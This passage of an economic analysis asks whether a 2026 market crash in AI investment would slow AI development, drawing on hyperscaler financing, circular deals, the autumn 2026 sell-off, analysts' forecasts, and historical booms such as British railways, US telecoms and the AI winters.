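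Sløk's argument is stronger for buildings than for chips because, as the ECB points out, many of the debts will outlast the chips they paid for. A patient lender won't ask for its money back early, but it can still lose that money, and it can refuse to make the next loan.

Hyperscalers can also obtain data centres without borrowing, by leasing them from a builder that borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the lease appears on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only when the data centre comes into use. Meta used a joint venture for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre. The investment company Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

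The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) estimates that eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

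In a downturn, these commitments would keep some construction going, because the hyperscalers have promised to pay whether or not they find customers. The payments would also use up cash that could have funded new projects. Each lease would add debt to the hyperscalers' balance sheets when it began, and their credit ratings could fall.

Suppliers also finance their own customers. Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, and has backed loans for customers' data centres. Suppliers are likely to withdraw this support when customers need it most, because their own sales and share prices fall at the same time.

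### How circular deals magnify gains and losses

In a circular deal, a company pays a customer or partner, and some of the money comes back as sales. In a hypothetical example, an AI laboratory earns $5 billion a year from its customers and spends all of it on computing power from a cloud company, which spends 80% of its revenue on chips from a chipmaker. The chipmaker then starts investing $10 billion a year in the laboratory. Later, the chipmaker stops investing, and the laboratory's customers cut their spending by a fifth.

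| Yearly amount | Before the deal | During the deal | After it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers pay the laboratory | $5 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Chipmaker invests in the laboratory | – | $10 billion | – |
| Laboratory pays the cloud company | $5 billion | $15 billion | $4 billion |
| Cloud company pays the chipmaker | $4 billion | $12 billion | $3.2 billion |

During the deal, chip sales triple even though customers pay no more than before. Investors who see only the sales may then value all three companies more highly, and the chipmaker can record a profit on its stake in the laboratory. Real companies already report similar gains. The ECB notes that the "other income" of Alphabet and Amazon includes gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic.

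Debt makes the fall worse. Suppose the cloud company owes its lenders $2 billion a year and has no other costs. During the deal it has $3 billion left after buying chips, so it can pay them. Afterwards it has only $0.8 billion left, so it has to cut its chip purchases further, to $2 billion. Chip sales have then fallen by $10 billion, although customers have reduced their spending by only $1 billion.

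A circular deal can still pay off. If customers are paying the laboratory $15 billion a year by the time the chipmaker stops investing, the laboratory can pay for the computing power itself. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a deal is heading for this outcome, and the ECB says that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and five ECB colleagues, 2026) lists circular financing among the boom's similarities to the years before the 2008 crisis.

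Investors who buy AI shares with borrowed money can make a fall in prices worse. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 billion of its own, borrows $20 billion and buys $30 billion of shares. A 20% fall costs it $6 billion and leaves it with $4 billion of its own money. To get back to two borrowed dollars for each of its own, it has to sell half of its remaining $24 billion of shares and repay debt, and the sale pushes prices down further. In July 2026 the fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after borrowing to bet on AI. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, according to Colliander.

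### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Debt markets weakened before share prices did. AI bond sales had dropped by September, but the main US share indexes did not peak until early October. In one week in mid-October, CoreWeave's shares fell by 23.6% and some of its bonds traded at prices that implied a serious risk of default.

In late October, Alphabet and Amazon reported negative free cash flow for the third quarter. Investors were also unhappy about how much the technology companies planned to spend, and shares fell sharply on 30 October. A weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed to the fall, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

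| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | News at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October | −2.9% | −1.8% | Big technology companies' results; weak Intel forecast |
| 5 November | −5.5% | −4.4% | Midterm elections two days earlier |
| 19 November | −2.3% | – | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −3.7% | Reports of a US inquiry into Nvidia's accounting |

On 5 November, the S&P 500 had its largest one-day fall since April 2025, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $2.3 trillion of value. Prices then partly recovered, with the S&P 500 rising from 7,354 at the close on 5 November to about 7,560 at the close on 13 November, judging by its later weekly loss.

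Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, so the company received roughly $79 billion before fees. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell 8% the next day.

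Reports of the listing give different values for Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* gives $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, while Bhuiyan's (2026) *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* gives $1.3 trillion at a higher share price. The two figures probably rest on different share counts, perhaps because only one includes employees' stock options.

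Nvidia's shares fell by 23% that week, even though it had reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had resigned as chief executive earlier in November amid a personal scandal. Prokerala's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) describes the reports of an accounting inquiry that appeared on 20 November. By then Nvidia's share price had fallen by 46% in seven weeks, and the company had lost about $2.6 trillion of value, according to 凤凰网's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%，英伟达狂泻14%* (2026).

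The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% over the week, its largest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the company's shares rose sharply.

### How much of the fall was about AI?

Higher interest rates hurt companies whose profits are far in the future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $46 today if investors want an 8% annual return, and about $42 if they want 9%. In November the yield on ten-year US government bonds was close to 5%, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. But on 5 November, one of the worst days, that yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, so a rise in long-term rates didn't cause that day's losses.

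Politics is a better explanation for the losses on 5 November. Voters had backed limits on data centres and the Democrats had retaken Congress, which cast doubt on future projects, as 财新网 reported in *美国数据中心股持续遭抛售 下半年20余个项目被取消* (2026). The chip designer AMD fell by 17.3%, Nvidia by 9.3% and the power equipment maker GE Vernova by 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2% to 4%. This pattern fits the political explanation, because investors who expect fewer data centres should mark down the companies that supply them more than the companies that would have paid for them. It is puzzling, though, that the Dow Jones index had risen by 3% on the day after the election, when investors already knew most of the results.

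Nvidia lost roughly $0.9 trillion in value in the week to 20 November, less than a quarter of the more than $4 trillion lost by all Nasdaq companies. Its crisis may also have frightened investors away from other companies. But the Dow, which contains fewer technology companies, fell by 8% that week, almost as much as the Nasdaq. So investors were probably worried about the wider economy as well as AI.

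Over a longer period, the gap between AI companies and the wider market is clearer. From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5%, the Nasdaq by 17.9% and the S&P 500 by 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Doubts about AI spending and Nvidia's own problems probably explain much of that gap, while interest rates help explain why almost everything fell.

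### Which plans had changed by early December

On 7 December, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, lowered its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026) stresses that these are lower expectations, not spending cuts the companies had already made.

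The reduction for neoclouds is about $129 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what analysts expect hyperscalers to spend. It still matters to AI developers because neoclouds rent computing power to Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

According to one count, at least 47 large US data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused between January and mid-October 2026, and Caixin reported more than 20 cancellations in the second half of the year. Many of these projects had problems with power or permits, so they are weak evidence of the market fall's effects. Nvidia said that it would be "disciplined and selective" about backing customers.

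Demand for chips had not visibly weakened. In mid-November, companies that rent out chips still reported having customers lined up for years ahead (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

Even CoreWeave could still raise money. At the end of November it was seeking a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). If the benchmark were 4%, the interest rate would be 7.25%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's riskiest bonds in October. Lenders apparently trusted Meta to pay even when they doubted that CoreWeave would. On 7 December, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in its shares, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

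### What companies would cut first

A company deciding what to cut should ignore the money it has already spent. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and the company has paid $7 billion when a crash reduces the finished building's value to $5 billion. The project will lose money overall, but the company should finish it, because spending the last $3 billion gets it a building worth $5 billion. A company that had not yet started should cancel. Projects without foundations, power or customers are therefore the easiest to drop.

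Neoclouds would probably cut back first, because they need new money to grow and pay the most for it. The sizes of Bloomberg Intelligence's reductions are consistent with this. According to Jeong, some executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten. Start-ups that depend on selling shares, including some with good technology, would come under pressure at about the same time.

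Hyperscalers would drop their least promising new sites next, but would be slower to abandon the whole expansion. Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, whose forecast Ma describes, expects them to keep replacing old equipment, seek economies of scale and continue competing for the lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. If a contract requires payment whether or not the chips are used, cancelling a training run saves a laboratory almost no cash, but it can use the chips to serve paying customers instead. It would have good reason to do so if investors stopped funding it while demand stayed strong. If customers cut back, the laboratory could use the idle chips for experiments. A fall in demand could therefore leave more chips for research in the short run than a shortage of investment would, even though it is worse for the laboratory's finances.

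Companies would cut payments under signed contracts last, but a contract still depends on the weaker company being able to meet its obligations. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud. Anthropic may be able to leave the contract if Nscale fails to finance a data centre in West Virginia or misses the delivery date. A funding problem at a neocloud could therefore deprive a laboratory of computing power it had expected and could still afford.

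### How large a fall forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect AI spending to keep growing in 2027 and to grow much more slowly in 2028. The figures below come from 蕃新聞, Ma, and China National Radio's report on JPMorgan's forecast. The forecasters don't all count the same companies.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly spending roughly flat by early in the year |
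| Goldman Sachs | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Up about 40% | Up 7% to 9% |
| Entext | Up about 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics (Redwood) | Slower growth | Down about 10% |

The forecasts differ mostly in how high spending will go before it levels off. Even if spending grows by only 25% in 2027, as the research firm Entext expects, and then falls by 10%, it will be about 12% higher in 2028 than in 2026. None of these forecasts includes a collapse. They may all be too low, since forecasters have mostly underestimated AI spending so far, or all be too high, since economists rarely predict a crash in a particular year.

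JPMorgan estimates that building 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 will cost $7 trillion. It also estimates that AI companies will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from their own cash, so its forecast depends on the companies' profits as well as on lenders.

Redwood expects a small effect on the US economy. She estimates that growth in AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025. Flat spending would remove that contribution, and a 10% fall might take 0.1% off US output. She expects a larger effect in Asia, where slower growth in AI investment could reduce economic growth in 2027 by about three percentage points in Taiwan and one in South Korea.

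Imports explain much of the difference. If an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that pays for imported servers, only $3 billion adds to US output. If the company cancels the project, most of the lost production is abroad, in economies much smaller than the US economy.

Sløk thinks the United States is more exposed. He attributes 65% of US economic growth so far in 2026 to AI, according to the Chinese news service 财联社. That would be about 1.7 percentage points if growth for the year is 2.6%, far more than Redwood's 0.3. The two figures cover different years and may differ in how they count imports and the effects of rising share prices. Redwood also estimates that the past year's share rally raised US output by about 0.4%, because people spend more when their shares go up, and expects a sell-off to do similar damage. Bank of America's economists warn that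 a sudden collapse in AI investment would hit shares, consumption and jobs together and raise the risk of a recession, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026), a machine-written summary of bank forecasts.

### Would a crash delay AI much?

The best argument that a market fall wouldn't reach AI developers is that the hyperscalers could pay for a lot of construction without outside money. According to Epoch AI's trends, the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow roughly matched their capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Without borrowing, they could still spend about $770 billion a year, as in 2026, if their sales held up and they stopped returning cash to shareholders. That is about 30% less than the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect for 2027. If operating cash flow kept growing by 23% a year, the shortfall would be only about 14%.

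Anthropic also has a cushion in the $79 billion from its listing, though this protects its present scale much better than its rate of growth. In November it was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing power. The money would cover two years at that rate, even without revenue, but less than a year if spending kept quadrupling every year.

Existing chips would keep running after a crash, and cheaper memory would help whoever was still buying. The weakest of the optimistic arguments is that governments would rescue the industry for reasons of national security. Many governments already have high debts and pay more to borrow than they used to, and American voters have just supported limits on data centres.

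The case for a long delay starts with the risk that this operating cash would also fall. Some of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue comes from AI laboratories and start-ups that pay with investors' money. If that money stops, the hyperscalers lose sales as well as access to lenders. A recession would also reduce advertising revenue, which funds much of what Alphabet and Meta build. Profits could also fall far short of expectations because those expectations are so high. Lagarde notes that analysts expect earnings per share in the S&P 500's technology sector to grow by around 45% a year for the next three to five years, which would roughly triple them in three years.

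A financial shock alone would therefore probably stop spending from growing rather than halve it. By the estimates given earlier, one year of slower growth after a 10% cut would delay AI capabilities by about five months. A delay of years would require a long slump in which both customers and investors stopped paying.

### Would a US bust help China?

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are eight months behind the leading American models. If American developers were delayed by five months and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the gap would shrink to three months.

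But Chinese companies are also showing signs of caution. Alibaba has said that it may lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is weighing how to get more from its AI spending in 2028, according to the China National Radio report. These hints about future plans suggest that worries about returns have spread beyond Wall Street, though TrendForce's October forecast still had Chinese companies contributing to rapid growth in 2027. If Chinese and American companies slowed by the same amount, the gap between them would stay about the same.

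A slowdown at the leading American labs would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new methods and models to learn from. Cheaper memory and spare factory capacity would help them only if they could buy the chips they wanted, which depends partly on US export controls.

Chinese progress could also help cause an American bust. Lagarde lists price competition from a cheaper open-source model among the events that could push AI revenue below expectations. If that model were Chinese, Chinese developers would already have been catching up before the crash, and American companies would have less revenue to spend on recovering their lead.

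## What earlier booms and busts did to new technologies

Investors in British railways and American telecom networks lost fortunes when those booms ended, but train travel and internet use kept growing. When governments and companies lost faith in AI in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s, research shrank and the field took years to recover. Much of the difference is that the railway and telecom booms had paid for tracks and cables that people could still use after the crash, while AI research depended on continued funding.

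### British railways in the 1840s

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament approved is a rough measure of investors' enthusiasm. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 in 1850 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all the money for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. The same share of the US economy in 2010 would have been more than $1 trillion, or about 7% of GDP. Epoch AI's trend implies that five hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026, about 2.4% of a US economy of roughly $32 trillion.

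The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, as Odlyzko reports in *The Railway Mania* (2012). But railway spending peaked two years after share prices did. Even in 1850, companies invested more than in any year before 1845, because finishing a half-built line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

Use of the railways also kept growing. In this table, the last column multiplies the two before it.

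| Year | Miles open | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Total revenue doubled in seven years, but the network tripled. Promoters had told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a year before running expenses, or 10% of its cost. New lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500, or 2.5% to 5% of their cost. Some companies also committed accounting fraud, but Odlyzko argues that the fraud hid the poor returns for a while and did not cause them.

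It is hard to say when traffic caught up. Revenue per mile was rising again by 1851 but was still about a third below its 1844 level. At the 1851 growth rate, a full recovery would have taken about six more years. Investors funded another boom in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the 1840s boom (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

An earlier boom helps explain why investors ignored the warnings. Railway shares had also soared in the mid-1830s and crashed in 1837, but the lines opened a few years later and made money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that episode wildly speculative yet profitable. By 1843, people who had sold in the crash seemed to have made a mistake, so the crash had been a poor guide to whether the lines were worth building.

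Accounts differ on how much the later bust hurt everyone else. The economist Paul Krugman writes that the fall in railway spending pushed Britain into "a nasty recession". William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told the economist Tim Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s (Harford, 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*). Both could be right, since laying off railway builders can cause a recession without a banking crisis.

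### US telecoms and the internet

In 1996, a new law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, just as fibre optics and the internet were changing what a network could carry. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that the law and the new technology together made demand very hard to forecast, and the forecasts were badly wrong. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion.

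The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Telecom companies cut their capital spending sharply in 2001 and 2002, and many went bankrupt. One of them, Global Crossing, listed about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million.

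Meanwhile, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to about 30% in 2005. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, also for the Richmond Fed, concludes that demand eventually caught up with the networks, but gives no date. A simple formula shows what the date depends on:

years to fill a network = log(capacity / use) / log(yearly growth factor of use)

A network with ten times the capacity that customers needed would fill up in about 3.3 years if traffic doubled every year. Engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each fibre, which made the glut last longer. A reasonable guess is that the extra capacity became useful in the mid-2000s. YouTube launched in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007.

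O'Trakoun also compares the telecom boom with the AI boom. Investment in communications equipment rose by 37%, after inflation, between early 1995 and the third quarter of 1997. Investment in information processing equipment and software rose by 23% over the same length of time after ChatGPT's release. The second category includes office laptops and ordinary business software, so the overall figure obscures most of the growth in AI investment. Construction is easier to compare. Spending on data centres nearly tripled in the period after ChatGPT's release, while spending on telecom buildings rose by only 8% in the earlier period and did not surge until 1999.

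According to a Richmond Fed (2026) article, AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, a larger share than the dot-com boom contributed. The figure probably overstates the effect on US output, because companies import much of the equipment.

### The two AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when funders lose interest in AI. Nobody kept consistent records of AI funding in these decades, so the sums below are approximate.

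The first AI winter followed two critical reports. In 1966, a US government committee concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and federal funding for machine translation almost stopped. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had not delivered what researchers had promised. His main technical complaint was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because of the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. With ten options at each step, a program that tries every sequence of moves must check 1,000 sequences for a three-step puzzle and 10 billion for a ten-step one.

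After the report, Britain supported AI research at only a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the armed forces to fund only research with a direct military use, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut back its open-ended AI grants. Leading American laboratories had been receiving a few million dollars a year each.

Some research continued, including at Stanford, where a team in the 1970s built MYCIN, which used several hundred hand-written rules to recommend antibiotics. It became a model for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems revived funding from about 1980. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each computer order needed, and was thought to be saving tens of millions of dollars. By 1985, companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI.

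Many companies working on AI bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. In 1982, Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic, and it spent more than ¥50 billion on the project. Britain and the United States started large programmes in response.

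The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. Companies also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain, because every exception needed another rule and new rules could conflict with old ones. DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s. The Fifth Generation project produced working machines, but cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them and the project had little commercial effect.

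This bust left almost no equipment worth buying, but some ideas survived. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train neural networks by passing information about errors backwards through them. Researchers kept improving neural networks during the winter, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read cheques. The current era of AI began in about 2012, 25 years after the Lisp machine crash.

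The winter probably caused only a small part of that delay. Neural networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1990, which later came from the internet and video-game graphics chips. With more funding, researchers might have found some methods earlier, but they would have lacked the hardware to use them at scale.

### Why the outcomes differed

The present boom has something in common with each of these cases.

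| Earlier boom | What it left behind | What the AI boom shares with it | What is different now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways | Track that lasted for decades | Rival companies building for the same customers; spending that continues after shares fall | Chips age within years; companies and lenders supply most of the money |
| US telecoms | Fibre that lasts for decades | Heavy borrowing by weaker companies; suppliers financing their customers | Most AI chips are in use; the biggest builders have other profitable businesses |
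| AI before the first winter | Methods and trained researchers | Research that depends on promises about future abilities | Customers pay for AI on a large scale |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Methods and trained researchers | Costly specialised hardware that something cheaper could replace | The same systems do many kinds of work, without hand-written rules |

How long an asset lasts matters because demand takes time to catch up with capacity. Suppose a crash leaves AI data centres with five times the capacity that customers want. If use then grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent demand, the data centres fill up in about eight months. If use doubles every year, they take 2.3 years to fill, and if it grows by 30% a year, they take about six years, the full useful life Alphabet assigns to its servers. Unlike fibre, AI chips would lose much of their value over that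 time, though the buildings and power connections would still be useful. Demand would therefore have to keep growing fast after the crash for an AI glut to benefit later users much as the telecom glut did.

A bust's effect on a technology also depends on which spending stops. By the time of the telecom bust, companies had already spent most of the money on buried cable, and bankruptcy passed the networks to owners who could charge less. The AI winters cut funding for salaries, student places and computer time, so work stopped when the payments did. In an AI bust today, existing chips would stay in use under new owners, as the telecom networks did, but a laboratory that rents its computing power with investors' money would have to run fewer experiments. Users might notice little at first, but the effect on research could be closer to that of an AI winter.

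### What studies of finance and invention have found

Economists have tried to measure these effects across thousands of companies, which avoids relying on a few famous cases.

High-tech companies pay for research from their own cash flow and by selling shares, and both sources vary widely over a cycle. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, modelled how R&D spending at US high-tech companies responded to each, and found significant effects at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s. The difference between young and mature companies suggests that finance itself mattered. Good research opportunities can raise share prices and research budgets together, but if they were the whole explanation, research at mature companies should have responded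 similarly.

A bust also changes which start-ups get money. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched venture capital deals to 2.68 million US patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly changed. Venture-backed companies' share of all patents fell by 5.6%, from about 3.6% to 3.4%.

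Patent quality, which Howell and colleagues measured by citations from later patents, also fell. In normal times, a patent from an early-stage start-up was about two percentage points more likely to be among the most-cited 1% than a patent from a company without venture capital. In recessions, it was only one point more likely. Late-stage start-ups showed no decline.

Two further results suggest that a shortage of money was an important cause of the decline. Companies that patented in both good and bad times did not become less inventive in recessions, so the decline came from a change in which companies were patenting. Early-stage start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession also showed no fall in quality. Howell and colleagues conclude that investors became less willing to back risky new companies, partly because they were saving cash for companies they already owned.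 They also cite a finding that, after the dot-com crash, venture funds with heavy losses in information technology were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology firms.

Most of these recessions were not crashes in one technology, and AI developers often keep their inventions secret or publish them freely, so patent data exclude much of their work. The results still suggest that an AI bust would hurt small new laboratories with unusual ideas more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

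*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. About 27% went bankrupt. Start-ups first funded in "hot" markets, when many others were also getting money, were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more and had more patents and citations than public companies first funded in less active markets.

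Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that companies funded in booms failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more. They would expect this pattern if investors took more risk in booms. If investors had simply become careless, they would have backed worse companies, and even the survivors would have been worth less. The same investors, especially the most experienced, changed what they funded as the market heated up.

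Hot markets might just be times when there are more risky ideas to fund. To check this, the researchers looked at money raised earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often invest in buyout and venture funds together, so a good year for one tends to help the other, whatever start-ups are inventing. Riskier and more innovative deals also followed when venture funding rose for this reason. The test would fail if whatever attracted money to buyout funds also predicted a wave of risky inventions a year or two later, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

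An earlier draft, from 2011, gives an idea of the size of the effect, though it used a different sample of 14,667 start-ups and a different test of causation. In it, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that a typical rise in market activity (one standard deviation) went with a 20% lower chance that a start-up would list its shares and a 6% higher value if it did. Together, these figures imply that the average start-up funded in a hot market produced about 15% less value from share listings (0.80 × 1.06 ≈ 0.85). This suggests that, for investors, the bigger successes did not fully make up for the extra failures, though the calculation leaves out acquisitions and benefits to anyone other than the owners.

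Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti's *Crisis Innovation* compares American areas that the Great Depression hit harder with areas that it hit less. Patenting by independent inventors, then the largest source of patents, dropped suddenly in the harder-hit areas and stayed low. The drop appeared in every major field of technology, so the decline of a single industry cannot explain it. But the patents that these inventors still filed were better on average, enough that total later citations did not fall noticeably. The country therefore lost many inventions, but probably fewer of the important ones. Some inventors also moved to established companies, which the crisis had hurt less, so more of the work took place inside large companies. A similar shift in AI would strengthen the hyperscalers' own laboratories.

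### Are bubbles useful?

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos has argued that industrial bubbles can be good for society even when investors lose money. According to the theory Harford explains, a successful inventor soon faces imitators, and competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. Cautious investors know this and fund too little, so some overexcitement could bring spending closer to what would be best for society.

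Society may gain a lot even when investors lose money. Harford cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. (The 2.2% given earlier is another of Nordhaus's estimates.) Suppose investors spend $100 billion on a technology and get back only $37 billion. If that $37 billion is 3.7% of the total benefit, everyone else gains $963 billion, far more than the $63 billion the investors lose.

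But 3.7% is an average, and investors in a bubble fund projects they would otherwise have rejected. The first railway between two towns saves passengers days of travel, while the third mostly takes passengers from the other two. The *Edinburgh Review* complained in the 1830s that two, three or four rival lines often started at once. Quinn told Harford that building through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. His comparison does not prove that Britain would have been better off without the mania, because central planners also make mistakes and might have built less or started later.

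Waste also harms people who never invested. Engineers who build a duplicate line, or a data centre that nobody needs, cannot work on something else. In the AI boom, the shortage of memory chips has already made phones more expensive.

Croucher argues instead that a crash could impose discipline by pushing companies towards AI products that pay for themselves, and that a slower build-out might calm the political backlash against data centres. Croucher acknowledges that a long crash could also cut off funding to promising start-ups along with speculative ones. The venture capital studies suggest that investors do not distinguish between the two very well in a downturn, since they cut back most on young companies with the most original work.

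A bubble seems easier to defend when it funds experiments than when it funds duplicate infrastructure. Nobody knows in advance which of 20 new training methods will work, so funding all 20 can be sensible even if 19 fail. With infrastructure, a company can often see beforehand that three rivals are building for the same customers. The AI boom funds both, but by far the most money goes to data centres and chips, where a bubble is harder to defend.

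### The technologies that did not come back

All these comparisons have a selection problem. People who argue that busts do little harm usually choose railways, electricity or the internet, because everyone knows how those turned out. They seldom mention technologies that failed after their bust. Suppose 20 technologies go through a boom and bust, and eight recover. If writers discuss six of the eight successes but only one of the 12 failures, their readers will think that six in seven recover, when the true figure is two in five.

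The railway booms had failures too. Harford notes that promoters in the 1830s proposed trains driven by sails and by rockets. In 1847, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel opened an "atmospheric" railway in Devon, which used air pressure in a pipe between the rails to push the trains. The company gave up on it after about a year. Hydrogen fuel cells are a more recent example. Shares in Ballard Power Systems, a leading maker, soared in 2000 and then lost more than 90% of their value, and hydrogen cars are still rare more than 25 years later.

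AI already has more than a billion users and large revenues, which hydrogen cars never had, so it is unlikely to disappear after a crash. The selection problem matters more for predicting how quickly AI would recover. The list of failures also depends on when someone writes it, since a historian in 1995 could reasonably have included neural networks.

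## How the need for revenue changes when AI is released and adopted

Many people use AI for free, and some paying users cost more to serve than they bring in. Investors cover the difference as long as they expect to profit later. The availability of investment therefore affects how much users pay for AI and how soon new products reach them.

### Selling below cost

Suppose an AI assistant costs $30 a month per customer to run and sells for $20. The company loses $120 on each customer in the first year. If running costs then fall to $10 a month, it earns $240 from each customer who stays two more years, for a total profit of $120. It doesn't recover the loss on customers who leave after the first year. Companies can finance these early losses more easily when capital is cheap, and competition for users makes the losses harder to avoid.

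Companies have sometimes lost money even on expensive plans. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected. That November, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of a cheaper plan.

Agents have made the problem worse because they carry out tasks with many steps and may work for hours on a single request, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. SpaceX launched an agent called Grok Bot in August 2026, and by early October it had 800,000 paying weekly users, twice as many as in September. When a customer's usage allowance ran out four days early, Elon Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*).

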